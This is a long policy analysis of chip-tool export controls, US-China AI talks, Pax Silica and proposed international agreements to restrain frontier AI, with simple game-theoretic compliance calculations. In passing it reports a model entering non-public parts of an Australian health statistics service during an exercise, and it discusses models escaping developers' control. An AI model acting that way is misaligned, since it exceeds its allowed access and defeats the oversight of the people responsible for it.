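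China's controls on rare earths affected many more companies. China introduced them in 2025 in response to American trade measures, but they also hurt European manufacturers, as Reiners (2026) points out in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*. That October, China announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence, a requirement that closely resembled the American de minimis rule. China suspended this requirement the next month as part of a truce with Washington.

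China has since created a more direct way to punish companies that follow American rules. Sjoerdsma (2026) described a Chinese decree against foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. The decree allows countermeasures and a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could face American penalties for serving a Chinese customer and Chinese penalties for refusing. Sjoerdsma would not speculate about how China might respond.

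The supplier formula shows how this could weaken American pressure. In the original example, an American penalty above 2 stopped a sale worth 10. If China would retaliate with a penalty of 3 when the supplier refuses to sell, the American penalty has to exceed 8. Washington could still stop the sale, but it would have to threaten an ally much more severely.

China has also taken several measures against Japan:

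- In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list, following an earlier round in February, according to Liu, Ding and Xing (2026), in *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*.
- In September it began requiring importers of a Japanese chip-making chemical, dichlorosilane, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent, as Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*.

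These measures are weak evidence that China was retaliating for Japan's chip-tool controls. China cited Japanese military policy to justify the June measures and described the September deposits as a response to unfairly cheap exports. Relations had deteriorated after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. On the interests view, the quarrel should make Japan more willing to restrict Chinese access to advanced tools. It also gives Japanese companies more reason to fear what China might withhold next.

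### Washington's own chip sales

The Trump administration allowed some American chip sales to China that it had previously blocked, while asking allies to give up sales of chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. A year later American officials were still considering H200 sales case by case, although Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped making the chip. Reiners attributes the administration's lax enforcement largely to the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

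Selling chips while restricting tools can be consistent. Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to develop their own, while a lithography machine could be used for years to make chips that replace American ones. But American officials had urged the Dutch to restrict tools partly because chips made with them could strengthen China's military. A Dutch refusal to sell tools does less to prevent that if China can buy similar or better chips from Nvidia.

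The sales also weaken Washington's position, as Martin and Mastanduno would expect. In October 2022 Washington could show that it was bearing costs itself, but by 2026 the Dutch could reasonably suspect that it would make exceptions for an American company that it would not make for ASML. Still, there is little direct evidence that this suspicion changed Dutch policy. Sjoerdsma did not mention American chip sales in his answers to parliament, and he would have had good reason to oppose the MATCH Act without them.

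Congress may now remove some of the inconsistency. Its leaders want to pass the MATCH Act along with other bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months. If both became law, American companies would share more of the cost. But Reiners notes that the White House could still decide how strictly to apply the MATCH Act, and Trump has tried to protect both Nvidia and his relationship with President Xi Jinping. The strictness of the rules that allies face might therefore change from one president to the next.

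### Why the old controls held and the new ones met resistance

The controls the Dutch added in 2025 are better evidence of consent than the 2023 controls, because the government already had its American exemption when it wrote them. The Dutch clearly would not adopt the MATCH Act's controls without pressure, because the government could already refuse far more licences and has chosen to keep judging applications individually.

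American pressure never went away, so the survival of the older controls doesn't show that they would outlast it. If the Dutch took ASML's older immersion machines off their control list, the American licence requirement for sales to factories making advanced chips would apply again. ASML would gain little, and the Dutch government would lose its authority over the sales. The pressure, consent and interests views all predict that the Netherlands would keep its controls under these conditions.

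The older controls also required much less than the new ones would. Even without EUV sales, ASML could still make about a third of its machine sales in China in 2025. The sponsors of the MATCH Act want the Dutch to stop much of this trade. As Downs and colleagues argued, a government's record of keeping modest promises is poor evidence that it will keep more demanding ones.

The bill's threat has won a small concession from the Dutch, but not the stricter controls themselves. According to Darroch, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, in June 2026 partly to persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. The threat has also brought other European governments into a dispute that Washington once handled mainly with The Hague. Supporters of pressure can reply that Congress hasn't yet passed the law,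 and that the Dutch may give way once the penalty is certain.

Supporters of consent would expect the Dutch to enforce their existing controls less carefully after being threatened. There is no public sign of this, but it would be hard to detect because licensing decisions are confidential. The interests view explains the dispute fairly well. Reiners argues that European governments have become much more worried about Chinese industrial competition but do not share Washington's interest in weakening China's AI companies. The Dutch want to keep advanced tools away from the Chinese military, and they accepted controls they could present as serving that purpose. They have much less reason to give up ordinary commercial sales in order to slow China's chip industry as a whole.

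## How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases, and what governments have built

The chip-tool controls unite the United States, Japan and the Netherlands against China. An agreement on the safety of frontier AI would instead need the United States and China to limit their own most capable models. The nearest precedent among the earlier cases is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it let the superpowers keep their weapons and mostly restrained everyone else. No government has yet promised another that it will limit its frontier models. Governments have built a supply-chain partnership, a channel for warnings between Washington and Beijing, and a series of summit declarations.

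### Whether the rivals want restraint

In the earlier example of two neighbours and the bomb, a government refrained if it thought the probability p that its neighbour would refrain was above two-thirds. Suppose the prize is instead a lead in AI, which the government values at 12, compared with 8 for having the only bomb. If the other values stay the same, racing is worth 12p + 4(1 − p), which is more than the 10p from refraining, whatever p is. Better inspections can't persuade this government to refrain, because it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

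Now suppose it comes to believe that very capable models might escape their developers' control. It might then value a lead at only 6, and a race in which both sides succeed at 1. It will refrain if 10p is greater than 6p + (1 − p), or whenever p is above one-fifth. A shared fear of the technology could therefore lead both sides to refrain even if they distrust each other a great deal.

American officials mostly talk as if keeping the lead in AI is what matters. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who has handled much of the diplomacy with China on AI, said in November 2026 that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,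 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

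The Qiushi essay is better evidence than a diplomatic speech, because its main readers are party officials rather than foreigners. But China gave up nothing by publishing it, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to urge caution on the country that is ahead. Limits on Chinese developers that slowed them down or lost them customers would be more convincing.

### What chips can and can't enforce

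Developers need many thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and American companies design the best ones. This gives Washington some leverage over China, though perhaps less than before. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own supply. He thought China's chip industry was probably many years behind. If so, China would still benefit from chips better than the H200, and Washington could offer access to them in return for restraint. Under the test set out earlier, though, Washington would be offering relief from a penalty it had created, and Beijing would probably see the offer that way.

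The leverage over other countries is much stronger. A government that wants large data centres usually needs American chips, and in November 2026 Washington threatened countries that let Chinese companies evade the controls by renting computing power abroad. If the United States and China agreed on limits, access to chips would be a good way to make third countries respect those limits. The two countries would then have the same role as the nuclear superpowers in Coe and Vaynman's model.

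No state has leverage over the United States similar to what chips provide. China can withhold minerals, as it has already shown, but this would be a crude way to enforce a limit on an American company's training run. Chips therefore strengthen the case for pressure on smaller states, but do little to strengthen it between the United States and China, the two states that matter most, so both would have to consent.

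### How soon others catch up

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. He compared benchmark scores, which don't capture everything a model can do. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is larger.

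Even so, China has a model only months behind the frontier, although its chip industry is years behind. Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign chips and rented others overseas, and researchers can learn how other people's models work even when their country is behind in hardware. A supplier coalition that controls chips can slow a rival's AI development but may not keep it far behind the frontier.

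Fast followers also make the last holdout more dangerous. In the three-seller example at the start, the holdout had to build every extra machine it sold. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, supplies the whole world at once, and no government can recall the copies. Suppose the leading American and Chinese companies stopped training for six months while a developer in a third country, three months behind, kept training at the usual pace. That developer would catch up after three months and be three months ahead when the pause ended.

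This points towards a broad agreement, which most countries would have to join willingly because two great powers can coerce only a few. Advocates of pressure can also use it to argue for acting early, while few developers are near the frontier and most still depend on American chips.

### What outsiders can check

Training a frontier model takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and many chips. Satellites can find the buildings and inspectors could count the chips, but it is much harder to establish what the chips are being used for. The same data centre can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or forecast the weather, and a finished model fits on a few portable drives.

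Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but this method would not detect the copying of a model, because the original stays in place. In the supplier formula, the chance of punishment, q, might be high for a government that secretly builds an enormous new data centre, but low for one that hides a training run inside a commercial data centre it has already declared.

Inspectors could raise q with access to computing records or devices attached to the chips, but only if the inspected government lets them in, and it would worry about losing commercial and military secrets. Companies build most frontier models, so the government would also need to know what its own companies were doing, which Japan's government did not know in the Toshiba case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, according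 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He warns that distrust could hinder even that exchange.

Weak verification favours consent over coercion, because a threat does little to deter a breach that nobody can detect. It also favours shallow agreements, because governments are unlikely to give up much in return for promises they can't check.

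### How fast the rules date

If a rule on AI took as long as the slowest additions to the Wassenaar list, open models would match today's best public models within months and then improve for more than two years before the rule was in place.

Limits on computing power become outdated in a less obvious way. Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size because those runs produce dangerous abilities, and better methods then halve the computing power needed each year. After three years, a developer could produce the same abilities with an eighth of the permitted amount. To keep preventing this, governments would have to halve the limit every year.

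This difference strengthens the case for pressure. Washington revised its chip rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024 without asking anyone's permission, while a coalition that decides by consensus would still have been negotiating. The alternative is to let a technical body update the limits, but members would then be consenting in advance to rules they haven't seen. Governments have rarely agreed to that for their own weapons.

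### Ranking countries for chips

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to extend American leverage over chips to nearly the whole world. It issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rule put most countries in a middle group and limited how much computing power each could import. A government could get a higher limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

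The higher limit was a threat to some countries and an offer to others. Companies in Poland and Singapore could previously buy most of these chips without a licence, so the limit was a new penalty for them. The United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023, so a guaranteed quantity was closer to a reward.

Even so, the Emirates, India and Singapore objected. They disliked having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, and said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

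The rule is weak evidence against coercion, although advocates of consent can cite it as a case where pressure lost the United States goodwill. American chip companies also lobbied against the rule, and a new president had little reason to defend it. Nobody knows whether the middle group would have complied. The rule also restricted who could have powerful AI without setting safety requirements for American models.

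### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

The Trump administration replaced the ranking with Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supplies that AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, another Washington think tank.

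Pax Silica's members promise to cooperate on supply chains and economic security. Japan and South Korea contribute chipmaking, Australia contributes minerals, and Qatar and the Emirates contribute energy and money. At least three members have committed funds through state investment vehicles. In return, members get what the Atlantic Council calls "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the export packages Washington is putting together, which makes the benefit smaller. The European Commission's announcement that the EU had joined, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), also mentions new opportunities for European business.

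Most members seem to have joined because the terms were attractive and undemanding. The Netherlands is a partial exception. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that it joined in June 2026 after staying out despite repeated American requests. The MATCH Act had given it a reason to please Congress.

In November 2026 the United States and nine other members went a little further with the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration creates no common control list and sets no binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). China's foreign ministry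 still objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI.

Pax Silica could make later controls easier to maintain. In the earlier example, Chinese retaliation worth 3 raised the American penalty needed to stop a sale from 2 to 8. If new sources of minerals cut that retaliation to 1, the penalty would need to exceed only 4. This would help a coalition against China, but nothing in the partnership's published aims limits what its own members build.

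Thirty-five countries signed the partnership's AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement is not a treaty, so a government that signed it could still join a safety agreement later, but critics at home could quote the statement against that government.

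### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They held the first round in September during trade negotiations, Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

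*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the almost identical sentences they published about both. The main difference is that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count under the agreement. EconoTimes adds that the public documents don't cover who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. These gaps would matter in an incident like one OpenAI disclosed, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model did the same to a Chinese service, Washington would have no agreed standard for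 deciding whether to call, and Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. That would be the first item directly relevant to frontier safety, but China's public summary didn't list it. The next round was due in November, but by 17 November neither government had announced a date.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Only the American side has reported this agreement. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a similar understanding that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding is firmer because both governments announced it,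 but it required little of them, since neither was planning to hand the decision to a machine.

Washington kept up the pressure during these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The meeting still went ahead, so cooperation at this level can coexist with such pressure. It is unclear whether it could if the talks required a major concession from China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new restrictions will test the détente.

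The connection with trade could help or hurt the AI talks. It gives the two sides something to exchange, as the European Community's budget dispute did during the Falklands sanctions, so Washington could offer lower tariffs or better chips in return for restraint. But the talks might also stop if the trade truce lapsed. The truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

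Former American officials told Chow that the talks are useful because they reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those comments too, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

### Summits, institutes and a rival organisation

Wider meetings began with Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of what they have produced is declaratory.

| Arrangement | Who agreed to it | What they agreed | Legal force |
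|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together | Declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | Publish safety rules, and stop work on a model if they can't keep its risks below limits they set | Voluntary company promises |
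| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Signatories include the United States, Britain and the EU | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it; national security is exempt |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Share research and test models together | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Declaration |

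The Seoul commitments come closest to limiting frontier models, but companies made them, and each company sets its own limits. The one treaty binds governments, but it is mainly about rights, and its national security exemption would exclude much of what a safety agreement has to cover.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both signed the Bletchley declaration but have not since agreed on a summit text that covers catastrophic risk as fully. The emphasis in the summits' names shifted from "safety" in Britain to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States removed "safety" from its AI institute's name in 2025, and the international network of institutes later did the same.

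The institutes may still be the most useful part of what governments have built, because their staff have practice in testing one another's methods, and any agreement with inspections would need people who can do that. But they cooperate voluntarily and each gives up little by doing so. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, this cooperation is weak evidence of how they would behave if a test result obliged a member to stop a profitable model.

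China has promoted a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. The proposal stresses sharing AI with developing countries, so China is recruiting members by inducement, as Pax Silica does. This appeals to many governments that the Diffusion rule had placed in the middle group. The United States is unlikely to join, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council two months later that it rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Because China is outside Pax Silica and the United States opposes a global organisation, the bilateral dialogue is the most likely place for the two to negotiate limits on frontier models.

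## How proposed AI safety agreements would win and hold members

Researchers have proposed several ways to restrain frontier AI internationally, but governments have not adopted any of them. The proposals differ most over who has to join first. One draft treaty starts with the United States and China. Others start with the allies that supply advanced chips, or use access to markets to recruit any state that will regulate its developers. Another plan has no members and relies on rivals threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

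### Starting with the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, and other states would join them.

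Members would give up a great deal. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Within 120 days, members would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into buildings they had declared. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a developer with fewer chips could not easily break the ban in secret.

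Members would also ban research into better training methods. Such research has been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, and if it continued, any fixed limit on computing power would soon be useless.

In return for joining, countries could keep running existing models and buy AI chips from other members. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders. Most countries can already buy these chips, so for them the offer is a threat to cut off their access if they don't join. A state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. Members would promise not to retaliate against whoever carried out such an attack.

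The draft resembles Coe and Vaynman's account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which two rivals cooperate to restrain everyone else. But that treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons, while the draft would burden the United States and China more than anyone else because they have the most advanced developers.

The two countries would also be hard to police. The council would decide by consensus, and it would have to approve any surprise inspection or finding that a member had broken the rules. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Inspectors would already be working at declared sites, but for hidden ones each country would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and, in the end, its own threats.

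Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They suggested building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some information sharing. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs would come next. They also warned that delay would make the treaty harder to enforce, because once finished models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to check how people use models as well as which ones they train.

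### Starting with the allies that supply chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought an arrangement among American allies was more likely than one that included China. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the main supplying countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that followed international safety rules. A new International AI Agency would judge whether states complied, and a state that failed could buy chips again once it did. The suppliers would also have to regulate their own developers.

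Belfield expected suppliers to join because they would not want reckless developers to move to a country with weaker rules. He also thought the chip trade would be easier to control than the nuclear trade. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Only about one in 400,000 chips would need to be controlled, so the control list could start very short. Lind and Mastanduno's account of how such lists grow gives reason to doubt it would stay short.

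Belfield modelled his plan on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which made full inspections a condition of sale. That rule left India short of nuclear fuel until the United States, wanting India as a partner, won it an exemption. Washington could do the same for a country where American companies want to build data centres. A more important difference is that India needed foreign uranium, whereas the country with the most advanced AI developers is also the leading chip designer. Threatening to withhold chips would therefore put the least pressure on the country where AI development is most dangerous.

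Belfield recognised that his plan would encourage smuggling and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He argued that China would at least have a way to regain access to chips. He also thought that advanced chips become outdated too quickly to be worth stockpiling. That now looks too optimistic, since stockpiled chips have helped Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier.

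*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relied more on rewards. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their frontier developers and keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models away from non-members. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. Those members could choose among cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash. The coalition could expel a member that broke the rules and cut off its access to frontier hardware and software.

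O'Keefe named the plan after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. He saw a danger that a state might accept chips or model weights and then leave with them. The history of nuclear technology illustrates this danger. India, for example, used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 nuclear test. AI suppliers could reduce the risk by renting out computing power from data centres they control, because they could stop the service if a member defected. But members would then depend on the suppliers' goodwill, which many governments would hesitate to do after the United States abandoned its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

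AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe pointed out, so withholding them harms ordinary business more. He thought the plan would work best if private companies built most frontier AI and governments regulated them in good faith. Governments may instead be lenient with their leading companies, as France was when it excused its machine-tool makers for breaking CoCom's rules.

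### Certification and access to markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify by meeting international standards for overseeing its developers. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country. A government with weak rules would therefore endanger the sales of all its exporters who used local AI, and those exporters would have a strong reason to lobby for better rules. A country that left, or lost its certificate, would lose those sales.

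The closest precedent for banning imports made with uncertified AI models is the detention of oil tankers that lacked a ballast-tank certificate. The ban would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether a car part was designed with an uncertified model, while an inspector can see whether a tanker has the right tanks. It would also hurt the members' own consumers, unlike the small tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, and would do little harm to outsiders until several large economies had joined. Because *International Governance of Civilian AI* covers only civilian uses, a government could avoid the rules by moving dangerous work into a military programme.

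Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, proposed that democracies make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards and apply border measures to uncertified AI services, which are easier to identify than goods made with AI's help. They expected the leverage from controls on computing power to be temporary, so they saw market access as a better long-term basis for a coalition.

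Other recent proposals rely less on exclusion. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a system in which accredited testers would certify AI products and countries would recognise each other's certificates. Companies would take part because certified products would be easier to sell. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which compares ten existing schemes for AI governance, argues that certification matters only when markets and public policy support it. Both focus on certifying AI systems, so a government with weak national rules would face much less pressure than under Trager's plan.

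### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of restraint that needs no agreement. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a state that controlled superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project in either case, and knowing this might deter a state from starting. The sabotage could include cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on them and their power supplies, according to Delaney's summary of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

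Under this plan, a state gives up its attempt to dominate and gains some assurance that its rivals will do the same. States do not join anything, and there is no procedure for leaving.

The threat to attack a rival's AI project is modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But a government usually knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, whereas it would have to guess how close a rival's training run was to superintelligence and act before the run succeeded. A mistaken guess could start a war over a harmless project. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race, although they think carefully designed deterrence might help to avoid one.

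*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to critics that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. That is a fair reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't show that they would hold a rival back for long. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, and the attackers lost a valuable source of information about what remained. A state could hide copies of an AI model much more easily than a stock of uranium.

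The table lists the proposals in order, from the one that relies most on threats to the one that relies most on shared interest.

| Proposal | Threat | Reward | Shared interest | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Attacks on dangerous projects | None | Neither side wants the other to have superintelligence | Nuclear deterrence |
| Certification of countries | Loss of export markets | Access to members' markets | Avoiding a race to weaken safety rules | Tanker certificates |
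| Secure Chips Agreement | Loss of advanced chips | Renewed access for states now cut off | Suppliers' fear of unsafe development elsewhere | Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule |
| Chips for Peace | Expulsion and loss of chips | Computing power, models and money | Preventing catastrophes | Atoms for Peace, with controls like CoCom's |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Sanctions and force, mainly against other states | Continued use of chips | American and Chinese fear of extinction | Non-Proliferation Treaty |

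### How long an agreement should last

Governments may be more willing to accept strict limits if they know how the limits will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered a cap on the computing power used for training, signed by NATO's members and China. He assumed that members could not physically stop one another from breaking the cap, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

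Finke recommended that the agreement end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

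The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have no end date, and a state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave. Before leaving, it would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still attack it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

Suppose members have frozen their AI development and an outsider is three months behind them. If the outsider keeps advancing at the usual pace, it will be one month ahead by the time a member can leave on four months' notice, and nine months ahead if the agreement requires 12. A long notice period is therefore safe only if members can stop outsiders, which Scher and colleagues propose doing by force if necessary. Shortening the period limits the lead an outsider can gain, but it also gives members less time to respond when a rival leaves.

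Past treaties have let powerful states leave with their strength intact. Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their surrender requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. The United States would be very unlikely to dismantle its chip industry just to leave a treaty lawfully. It would more likely break the rules, and the requirement would then mainly justify retaliation by other members.

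### What could hold a leading AI state

The supplier formula shows why such a state would be hard to keep in the agreement. A government complies if its gain from cheating, g, is smaller than the expected penalty, qp, plus the later losses, dv/(1 − d).

Suppose a country with a leading AI developer would gain 100 by secretly training a forbidden model, ten times the value of the sale in the original example. Other members have an even chance of punishing it, but the penalty would be only 10. The United States, for example, depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on it too much to cut it off. The country values the agreement at 5 a year, and d is 0.9. The expected penalty and later losses total only 50, so it cheats. The table shows the effect of different terms.

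| Terms of the agreement | Gain from cheating | Expected penalty | Later losses | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 100 | 5 | 45 | No |
| Better inspections raise the chance of punishment to 90% | 100 | 9 | 45 | No |
| Better inspections, with detection early enough to halve the gain | 50 | 9 | 45 | Yes |
| Better inspections, with a further penalty of 60 | 100 | 63 | 45 | Yes |
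| Better inspections and early detection, but only five years left to run | 50 | 9 | 18 | No |
| Original terms, but the country values the agreement at 11 a year | 100 | 5 | 99 | Yes |

Making punishment more likely achieves little when the penalty is small. If the chance of punishment stayed at 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 110, eleven times its original size, to deter cheating. Early detection helps more because it reduces what the cheater can win. If rivals discover a secret training run halfway through and restart their own, the cheater gets a much shorter lead. A credible threat of sabotage could also reduce the gain.

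A treaty could also create a larger penalty. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's large chip clusters, but do not include them in their draft. If a country's declared data centres were worth 60 to it, the switches would provide the extra penalty in the table. A government might accept this risk because its rival would have to accept it too, but the rival could also use the switches in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

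A five-year limit weakens the agreement because a cheater has fewer years of cooperation to lose. With one year left, the later losses would be only 4.5. The gain from cheating might also fall, since rivals would soon be free to resume training, but even a short head start could be valuable. Most of this problem would disappear if members confidently expected to renew the agreement.

How much a country values the agreement is harder to set in a treaty. Shared research and commercial benefits could raise that value somewhat, but much of it depends on how dangerous the government thinks a race would be. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing think that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as it was for the government in the earlier example that valued a lead in AI at 12.

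Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this view exaggerates the prize and understates the danger. The winner might not be able to dominate the losers, and it could lose control of its own AI. If a government came to agree with them, its gain from cheating might fall from 100 to 60 and the value it placed on the agreement might rise from 5 to 7 a year. Neither change would be enough alone, but both together would bring its expected losses from cheating to 68, more than the 60 it would gain, so it would comply even under the original inspections and penalties.
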